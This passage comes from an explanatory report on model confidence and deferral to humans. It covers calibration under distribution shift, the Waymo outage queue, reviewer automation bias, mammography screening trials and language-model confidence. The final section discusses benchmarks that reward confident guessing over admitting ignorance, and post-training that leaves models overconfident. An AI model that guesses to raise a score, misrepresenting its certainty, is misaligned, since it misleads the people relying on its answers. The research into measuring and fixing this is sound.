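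### New ages, breeds and species

Natural changes of setting have a similar effect, as Li and Hoiem found in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2020). They trained networks on part of each class and tested them on the rest. For example, they trained a network to tell men from women using faces of people aged 18 to 59, then tested it on children and older people.

| Task and unfamiliar cases | Error rate, familiar | Error rate, unfamiliar | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar |
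|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman, new ages | 2.8% | 14.7% | 1.3% | 10.9% |
| Cat or dog, new breeds | 1.6% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| Type of animal, new species | 10.4% | 29.1% | 4.8% | 18.7% |

When a classifier predicted people's sex with at least 99% confidence, it was 12 times as likely to be wrong about people from age groups missing from its training data as about people from age groups it was trained on. A system that asked for human help only when confidence was below 99% would not have sent any of these errors for review.

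Temperature scaling fitted on familiar cases cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on new species from 18.7% to 11.8%, and an ensemble of scaled networks cut it to 8.0%. Scaling helped because these networks were already overconfident on familiar cases, so the correction lowered their confidence on all inputs. It would do little for a network that was well calibrated on familiar cases.

Li and Hoiem also tried raising the temperature for inputs that a detector scored as novel. This barely helped, because the calibration set had too few novel cases to determine how much to raise it. When they fitted the method using unfamiliar faces, it did better than the scaled ensemble. They recommend collecting a small calibration set from a different source than the training data.

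### Satellite images under cloud

In August 2026, Lehmann and colleagues published a much harsher test. They used 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from everyday photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a final linear layer on the features for each of four collections of labelled satellite and aerial images.

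They then corrupted the test images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur, at five severities each. The lightest cloud covered about 20% of the pixels, and the heaviest covered all of them.

| Test images | Mean accuracy, all encoders | ECE, satellite-trained | ECE, photograph-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 66% | 17% | 7% |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
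| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 40% | 24% |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 15% | 69% | 43% |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 8% | 74% | 55% |

Almost every model became overconfident. Under the heaviest cloud, the average expected calibration error (ECE) across all 16 encoders was about 50%, which implies a mean confidence of around 65% at 15% accuracy. Low accuracy is expected under full cloud, but confidence has to fall with accuracy to be useful.

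The satellite-trained encoders were worse calibrated than the photograph-trained ones under every corruption at every severity. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this is because their features change less when an image degrades. The linear layer then produces similar logits, and therefore similar confidence, even though the features have lost just as much useful information. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and one satellite-trained encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but the smallest share of confident errors. The two groups also differ in design and size, and training on photographs often includes blurred and recoloured copies.

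Calibration on clean images was a poor predictor of calibration under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings of the encoders using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau between the rankings on clean images and under severity-3 cloud was 0.39 for accuracy and 0.07 for ECE. The encoder Swin-Tiny had the worst ECE on clean images (6.4%) and the best under severity-3 cloud (9%). Temperature scaling raised its ECE under cloud to 16%, so Swin-Tiny was probably underconfident on clean images, which kept its confidence closer to its accuracy when accuracy fell.

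None of the three remedies they tried restored calibration:

- **Temperature scaling**, fitted on 400 clean images, left the satellite-trained encoders' ECE under severity-3 cloud at 40%. They were nearly calibrated on clean images, so there was little to correct.
- **Ensembles** of five linear layers helped in part. They lowered one encoder's ECE under the heaviest cloud by 18 points but raised another's by 3. All five layers shared one encoder, so they could disagree less than the separately trained networks in the 2019 study.
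- **A Gaussian process**, a statistical model that averages over many possible functions, replaced the linear layer. It roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud without much change in accuracy, but tripled ECE on clean images, from 3.6% to 10.8%.

Lehmann and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improved when the system deferred the least confident 10% of images. The gain shrank to about zero as the corruption grew more severe, and for a few encoders it became negative. They conclude that confidence-based deferral can't catch errors the system makes with high confidence.

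Low accuracy partly explains this result. If only 15% of answers are right, deferring the worst 10% can raise accuracy to at most 16.7%, even with a perfect ranking. The study also reports a fairer measure, which is how far the average selective risk exceeds that of a perfect ranking. This excess rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 and 0.201 under cloud of severity 3 and 5. At these mean accuracies, a useless ranking would score roughly 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28. Confidence therefore probably still contained some information about which answers were right, but much less than on clean images. A system in this condition needs to defer every decision to a human.

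Lehmann and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, retraining the final layer on between 1% and 75% of the available images. The encoders' accuracy rankings at the two extremes were similar (tau = 0.75), but their calibration rankings were not (tau = 0.28). An encoder chosen for its calibration on a large data set may therefore be a poor choice for a project with few labels.

Simulated cloud only approximates real cloud, and a severity of 3 does not mean the same physical conditions in every collection. The encoders were also frozen, as they often are in practice, and fine-tuning them might change the results.

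### Where confidence held up

The photograph-trained encoders in the same study had an ECE of 4% under the lightest motion blur, almost the same as on clean images. One of them, a large Vision Transformer, still had an ECE of 4% at severity 3, where accuracy across all the encoders had dropped by 18 points.

Li and Hoiem found a similar case when they trained a network to recognize objects in one collection of photographs from the website Flickr and tested it on another, which different people had gathered at a different time. ECE rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%.

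Minderer and colleagues found that the calibration of the best image classifiers of 2021 declined slowly as inputs became less like the training data. They tested the networks on corrupted photographs, on drawings and sculptures of familiar objects, and on photographs chosen because an older network had misclassified them. For some families of networks, they judged that the loss of accuracy mattered more in practice than the loss of calibration. Larger networks tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean photographs, but were usually better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones.

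In the 2021 study, the families that were best calibrated on clean photographs generally remained so under shift. The satellite study may have differed because its 16 models all had an ECE between 2% and 6.4% on clean images, so their order depended on small differences. The families in the 2021 study differed more. Tests on clean images can therefore rule out a badly calibrated model, but they are not much help in choosing between well-calibrated ones.

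### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If confidence fails on unfamiliar inputs, a separate detector could find them and send them to a person. Many detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training examples.

Li and colleagues argue that a network trained only on familiar classes is poorly suited to detecting unfamiliar ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a standard distance measure to detect photographs of dogs as unfamiliar. The measure's AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them very similar features.

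Even when the features do differ, only some of the differences help a detector. Using only the most relevant combinations of features raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average for networks trained on ImageNet. But finding those combinations required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the combinations that worked best for one collection of images made detection worse on others.

Low confidence can also be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, and Li and colleagues note that this method is still among the best on standard tests. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, a confidence threshold that kept 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs also kept 78% of images of house numbers. Confidence is also low for ambiguous photographs of familiar classes. This suits a system that asks people for help, since those photographs need a person too, though Li and colleagues count it as a fault. The main danger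 is confident answers about unfamiliar classes, and Li and colleagues found that ensembles, larger networks and training on examples of outliers did not remove the underlying problem.

Lehmann and colleagues still consider internal features more promising than confidence, and point to TARDIS, a detector for satellite images that uses them. It is an open question whether such detectors lead to better-calibrated answers under shift. A detector can also send people too many cases, because an unusual image, such as a slightly blurred one, may still be easy to classify.

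### Monitoring a stream of cases

A detector that can barely tell whether a single input is unfamiliar may still reveal a change in a large batch through the average score. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, an AUROC of 53.7% means that the two averages are 0.13 standard deviations apart. In a batch of 1,000 images, all of them dogs (the unfamiliar class), the average score would be about four standard errors from normal, which is very unlikely to be chance. If only one image in ten were a dog, the difference would be 0.4 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance. Monitoring the average can therefore catch a change that affects most inputs, such as a faulty sensor, but easily misses a rare new class.

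Mean confidence can serve as an alarm in the same way. Under the heaviest cloud, mean confidence across the 16 satellite models fell from over 80% to about 65%, a drop that would be easily detectable in a batch of 1,000 images. But mean confidence may hardly have fallen for the models with an ECE above 70%.

The most dependable check is to have people label a random sample of the cases the system handled alone. In the earlier invented example, 6% of those answers were wrong. Suppose the operator labels 100 randomly chosen cases each week and raises an alarm if 13 or more are wrong. If the error rate stayed at 6%, false alarms would occur in fewer than 1% of weeks. If it rose to 20%, the check would catch the change within a week about 97% of the time, although the system would already have acted on that week's errors.

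### Reweighting, recalibrating and retraining

When the mix of familiar cases changes, an operator can reweight old test results to match the new mix, without any new labels. In the invented example, patients scanned with an unusual machine made up 6% of cases, and the system was wrong on 20% of those it kept. If their share rose to 30%, the reweighted results would predict an overall error rate of 9.4% among kept cases, instead of 6%. This assumes that accuracy on each machine stays the same. Reweighting can't help with a machine that wasn't in the old test, because there are no results to reweight.

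Adding unrelated images to the calibration set is an easy partial remedy for overconfidence on shifted inputs. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* tested it on real shifts in eight tasks, including new hospital scanners and new locations for wildlife cameras. Adding about one picture of a texture for every ten ordinary images improved the calibration of single networks, even on medical images. The added pictures probably work by lowering confidence generally, which would also explain why calibration got worse on familiar images.

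The same addition often harmed ensembles. The best method for ensembles under shift was to apply temperature scaling to each network before averaging, although scaling after averaging was usually better on familiar images. Ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained networks were the best calibrated overall.

The most direct fix is to retrain on labelled cases from the new conditions, but somebody has to notice the shift and collect the labels first. Fine-tuning without such cases may not be enough. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a 2026 test on real changes of region, sensor and date, in which the choice of fine-tuning method made little difference to accuracy on the shifted images.

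### A fallback chosen in advance

An operator can also set rules that ignore the network's confidence. A satellite system could send an image to a person whenever a separate instrument reports more than 20% cloud, and a hospital could do the same with scans from any machine not on its tested list. Rejecting inputs with values outside the normal range would block the extreme inputs of the ReLU theorem, but not the noise images that stayed within that range.

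These rules work even when the network is confidently wrong, but only for conditions that someone foresaw. They also need a safe default for when no person is free, such as taking no action. A shift in the inputs often affects many cases at once, so requests for help arrive together, as they did from driverless taxis during a power cut in San Francisco.

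## The people who answer the requests for help

The last premise of the safety argument is that someone will answer in time and that the answer will be better than the classifier's own. Whether someone answers in time depends largely on how many people are on duty.

### How many people it takes

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless vehicles. Each sends one request for help an hour, and each request takes a remote operator 30 seconds. That adds up to 30,000 seconds of work an hour, which occupies about 8 operators. If something causes every vehicle to send 20 requests an hour, the work occupies about 167 operators.

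Eight operators would be too few even on a quiet day, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. The standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length, gives these waits at one request per vehicle per hour:

| Operators | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 34 seconds |
| 10 | 49% | 9 seconds |
| 12 | 18% | 1.4 seconds |

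Twelve operators can answer only 1,440 requests an hour, while a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, at 20 requests each, would make 20,000. The queue stops growing only because waiting vehicles make no new requests, and by then more than 900 vehicles are standing still. Each waits about 38 minutes for an answer, drives for three minutes and requests help again. With 24 operators, the wait would still be about 17 minutes.

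### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis there, described what followed in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose well above usual and answers slowed, leaving some cars stationary at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

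Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and attributes the delays to a backlog of confirmation requests. The cars usually got through, but enough of them stopped to block streets. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that over 1,500 vehicles stalled and that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

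The figure of 1,500 probably counts stops rather than vehicles. Waymo had 829 vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The rest ended in manual retrieval, which agrees with the city's count of 63. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

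Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its vehicles began to have trouble. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause even longer delays than a staff shortage would. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. Answering the second car in a line doesn't help until the first has moved, so a queue that doesn't account for the cars' positions wastes some answers.

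Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In the queue example, cutting requests from 20 an hour to 2 would reduce the number of operators needed from 167 to 17, a difference no company could make up by hiring during an emergency.

The outage demonstrates the danger of simultaneous requests, but it does not establish that a confidence threshold failed, because Waymo has not published what triggers a request. Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, wrote to Senator Edward Markey that a car may ask for context in an ambiguous situation "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". Markey's office asked seven companies how often their vehicles need help, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to the office's report *Remote Back Seat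 Operators*.

According to McNamara's letter, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for more than 3,000 vehicles. If each request took 30 seconds, the agents could answer about 8,400 an hour, or fewer than three per vehicle. Most exchanges may be shorter, since McNamara says they last seconds and that the cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent replies.

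Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe when a request for help goes unanswered, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). A taxi that stops in an intersection has no safe default like this unless it can clear the intersection without permission.

### Deferred cases are harder for people too

In the earlier invented example, a classifier with 90% accuracy defers 3,000 of 10,000 cases, and would have got 580 of those wrong. Suppose the reviewer would be right on 92% of all 10,000 cases, which seems good enough to improve on the classifier. But the reviewer also finds the deferred cases difficult, and 600 of their 800 errors are among them. Deferring to the reviewer therefore adds 20 errors. An operator who uses the reviewer's overall error rate of 8% in the cost formula, instead of the 20% rate on deferred cases, will set the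 threshold too high.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) examines a system for sorting photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The cameras take far more photographs than conservation staff can check, and about seven in ten contain no animal. An ensemble of networks scores each photograph for the presence of an animal, and the system defers to a human when the score falls in a middle range. On past labels, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the ensemble 97.2%. Bondi and colleagues chose a range that defers about 1% of photographs and estimated that this would cut the time needed to check a month's photographs from 302 hours to about 3.

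Bondi and colleagues then showed 80 deferred photographs to 198 people recruited online. Without any information from the model, they were right only 58.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The drop from 96% exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because the online participants were not the original volunteers and had only brief training. The researchers had also picked the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half.

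People and the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. Without seeing the model's answer, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong. The model was right on 57.7% of all the deferred photographs. If participants were as accurate on each type of photograph as before, they would be right on about 60% of all the deferred photographs, so asking one of them would hardly improve on the model.

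Consulting several people helps only if their errors differ. If five reviewers are each right 60% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. Voting doesn't help when a distant animal looks like a bush to all of them.

Some photographs don't contain enough information for anyone to label them correctly. The cameras take bursts of three, and volunteers sometimes gave all three the same label even though the animal had left the frame by the last one. In a sample of 400 photographs, Bondi and colleagues found three labelled as containing an animal that they could not see. The other two photographs in the burst would help a reviewer with such cases, but more skill would not. A system that defers ambiguous cases should therefore let the reviewer pick an answer, get more information or choose a cautious action.

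### What the request tells the reviewer

Many evaluations of deferral combine a model's answers with decisions that people made earlier on their own, and some simulate the expert, as Yu and colleagues did in the river study. Both methods assume that a person answers a deferred case the same way as any other. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption by varying whether participants saw the model's answer and whether they knew that the model had deferred.

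Participants did best (61.9%) when they knew the model had deferred but could not see its answer. Bondi and colleagues did not measure time spent, but they suggest that people expected a hard photograph and concentrated more. Seeing the model's answer lowered accuracy on average. When participants saw the answer but were not told of a deferral, their accuracy rose 5.1 points on photographs the model had got right and fell 8.7 points on those it had got wrong. Participants already tended to agree with the model's right answers, so seeing its wrong answers could change more of their responses.

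Knowing that a model has deferred can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each condition is treated differently. Every clinician first decided three cases without AI. In the next six, one group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the software replaced every wrong prediction, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers the conditions whose predictions the software would withhold.

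| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The predictions, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen for other conditions may have distracted them. Bondi's participants had only one question per photograph, so neither problem could arise.

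The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such software and by only 2 among those who had. That suggests training might help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older people. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to the difference from the other conditions. Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to withhold using the correct diagnoses, whereas a real confidence threshold would let some wrong predictions through.

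On this evidence, the safest approach is to tell reviewers that the model has deferred, hide its answer until they have given theirs, and ask about each decision separately, though nobody has tested all three together.

### Wrong advice and rare requests

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Recent experiments find it in a minority of cases. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, and found that participants followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases among pathologists, whose performance generally improved with AI. The study did not find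 that time pressure made the bias more frequent, but there were too few instances to rule that out. Time pressure may have made the resulting errors worse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A review screen with a single "approve" button and a long form for objections would encourage people to approve wrong labels.

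There is less evidence on people who wait a long time for a request, like a driver whose autopilot disengages once a month. The report cites older research in aviation and monitoring, in which people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag. That is a reason for concern, but the experiments above gave participants one case after another, so they did not test how well people respond after hours without a request. A more accurate classifier would make the problem worse, because its reviewers would get fewer requests and less practice.

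A shared pool of remote staff avoids long idle periods. Waymo's agents answer a question from one car and then return to the pool, rather than watching particular cars. But this means an agent has to judge an unfamiliar scene in seconds. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators.

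Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers passed the same bus. A single incident doesn't establish an error rate, and investigators have not determined why the agent was wrong. But the car had correctly stopped, and it drove on only because it asked for help. Waymo's cars can reject an agent's advice, but this one followed it.

An operator can measure reviewers' speed and accuracy by mixing deferred cases whose answers are already known into their normal work. If these cases arrive at both busy and quiet times, the operator can also measure how much accuracy falls when the queue is long.

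### Breast screening, where the arrangement works

The best evidence that software can direct human attention well comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, although the great majority show no cancer. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

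*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to this arrangement or to standard double reading.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

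The difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the AI arrangement was not appreciably worse, and it did. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a simulation with old records. But the trial tested the software and the radiologists together, so it cannot separate the benefit of sending cases to one or two readers from the benefit of marking suspicious areas.

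A risk score is different from confidence in an answer. This hypothetical example uses a calibrated classifier's probabilities of cancer for three women to compare a confidence threshold of 0.95 with a rule that sends high-risk cases to two readers.

| Probability of cancer | Answer | Confidence | Confidence threshold | Risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | no cancer | 99.5% | acts alone | one reader |
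| 30% | no cancer | 70% | asks a person | two readers |
| 97% | cancer | 97% | acts alone | two readers |

The two rules treat the third woman in opposite ways. The risk rule also leaves a person in charge of the first woman, which matters because low scores are sometimes wrong. In a retrospective comparison, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, so about one in eight scored lower. MASAI therefore supports using a score to decide how much human attention a case gets, but it did not test a machine that acts without human attention.

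PRAIM, a study of about 462,000 women in Germany, came closer to using a confidence threshold. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software that scores each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). The software tags the least suspicious examinations, over half of the total, as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it shows an alert and the suspicious area, but only after a radiologist has judged the examination normal. It doesn't tag or flag the rest. Two radiologists still read every examination.

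Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests when they used it. The "safety net" alert shows radiologists the software's suspicion only after they have formed their own view. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the "normal" tag, which radiologists see from the start, may reduce false alarms by exploiting automation bias. Radiologists still found 20 cancers among the roughly 155,000 examinations with that tag in the AI group.

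Radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use the software, so the study was not randomized, and some preferred to use it for examinations they could already see were tagged "normal". Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and their result held up under several other methods, but MASAI is stronger evidence of a benefit. Some of the PRAIM researchers are affiliated with Vara, which makes the software.

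Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal", reading would have fallen by 56.7% and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software. This is the only part of the screening evidence in which no radiologist checks the software's "normal" tags, and it is a calculation from past cases. It counts the 20 cancers that radiologists caught despite the tag as missed, but it cannot count any that both the software and the radiologists overlooked. Such cancers come to light only when women develop symptoms or return for their next screening, so Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years.

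## Language models that decide for themselves when to ask

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, and a separate rule compares its confidence with a threshold. A language model writes text, so it can write a question or "I don't know" instead of an answer. The same network may then produce the answer, the confidence and the decision to ask.

Confidence is also harder to define for free text. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording, so the probability of a single right answer is split among wordings such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has an overall probability of 0.6%, whether or not it is correct.

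### Three sources of confidence

Token probabilities are most useful when a short label can stand for each answer. The model then works like a classifier, and a program can read its confidence from the label probabilities. *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) used this method in an assistant that decides whether to commit to a price quote. The label probabilities of its main model had an ECE of 1.6% without any correction. When the same model stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, the ECE was 12.5% and the ranking of errors was worse.

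Users can easily get a model to state its confidence as a percentage, even when the company behind it hides token probabilities, but that percentage is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, but not how often people who express it are right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than calibrated random guessing would have had.

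In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared the label probabilities of four models from 2024 and 2025 with the models' stated confidence on 1,000 factual questions, each with four options.

| Model | ECE, labels | ECE, labels after temperature scaling | ECE, stated | AUROC, labels | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
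| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 3.7% | 26.6% | 74.6% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 24.2% | 10.7% | 15.9% | 68.1% | 55.9% |
| Qwen 80B | 29.0% | 7.9% | 18.7% | 70.3% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.8% | 3.3% | 24.1% | 63.1% | 53.3% |

Isotonic regression brought the ECE of the stated confidence below 4%, but it could not improve the ranking, which was only slightly better than chance.

The third source is agreement between repeated answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, a clear sign of guessing. But they also asked it ten times how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3, so at least five of the ten answers agreed on the same wrong number.

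Agreement is also a coarse measure. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, had current small models classify each instruction to a robot ten times. The ten answers were unanimous on 74% to 98% of the instructions, so a threshold on agreement can't distinguish among most of them.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared all three sources on 50 hard science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement correlated most strongly with correctness, but stated confidence gave the lowest selective risk averaged over all coverages. With so few questions, either difference could be due to chance. None of the three was reliable enough to use alone.

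### What post-training does to calibration

Pretraining produces a base model that continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, often with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but no longer was after reinforcement learning.

Kalai and colleagues explain that base models tend to be calibrated because pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss. If a model's probabilities for some group of texts were all too high, scaling them down would lower the loss, so training tends to remove such errors. The same loss makes classifiers trained on small datasets overconfident because they memorize their training cases, which is much harder to do with the huge text collections used for pretraining. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers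 doesn't similarly push a model's probabilities to match its accuracy.

Recent work finds that the loss of calibration is common but reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from Qwen3-4B, a small model whose training had ended with reinforcement learning. Further training on example answers restored its calibration. More reinforcement learning raised accuracy but left the ranking of errors about the same. The training data covered the same seven benchmarks as the test, so the repair might not carry over to other tasks.

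*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, for models that reason at length, training for better confidence carried over in part to unfamiliar data. With confidence based on repeated answers, the training cut expected calibration error from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar data and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar data. The error on unfamiliar data after training was larger than the error on familiar data before it.

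The chat format may add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes miscalibration after post-training to models' overconfidence in their own answers. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are significantly less confident in the same answer when it comes from the user. Asking a model to "check your answer" is therefore a weak safeguard if it can see that the answer is its own.

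### Why tests reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning the point, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who train models to do well on such tests are training them to guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

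They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*:

expected score of answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*, as in Chow's cost rule. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering. At 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the same model loses 1 point on average.

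Some school exams and earlier benchmarks also deduct points for errors. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the question, because a hidden penalty forces developers to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single model can be best at every level of caution. They also want the main benchmarks changed in this way, because a few separate tests of honesty would have little influence if the best-known leaderboards still rewarded guessing.

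The argument explains why models guess, but the 2025 paper does not test whether models trained under the new scoring would guess less. Derner cites studies in which telling models about penalties barely changed how often they declined to answer, or changed it by much less than it should have. Adding a threshold to a prompt is therefore not enough to make a model follow it. The researchers in those studies gave instructions to models that were already trained, while Kalai and colleagues want to change what developers train for, so the proposal could still work.

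### Does confidence affect what a model does?

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models act on their confidence. They first made each model answer every question and measured its confidence from the label probabilities, corrected with temperature scaling. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, declining to answer.

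All four models declined more often when their earlier confidence was low. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty or its subject and wording. The last column of the table gives each model's implicit threshold, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or decline.

| Model | Accuracy when made to answer | Share answered when free to decline | Accuracy on those | Implicit threshold |
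|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 43.4% | 69.1% | about 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 18.0% | 76.7% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 56.2% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 72.8% | 57.1% | 38.4% |

DeepSeek's threshold would suit a test in which a wrong answer loses 2.9 points. But the threshold was soft, and the fitted curve implies that DeepSeek would decline a quarter of questions at 94% confidence and answer a quarter at 54%. Declining 82% of the questions raised its accuracy by 9 percentage points. If their confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Qwen could have answered just as many questions without error.

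These thresholds also depend on the wording of the request. Kumaran and colleagues advised the models to be "safe" rather than "sorry" and warned that some questions might have no right answer, although every question had one. A fifth model, Llama 70B, declined only 4% of the questions under the same instructions, and they left it out of the analysis.

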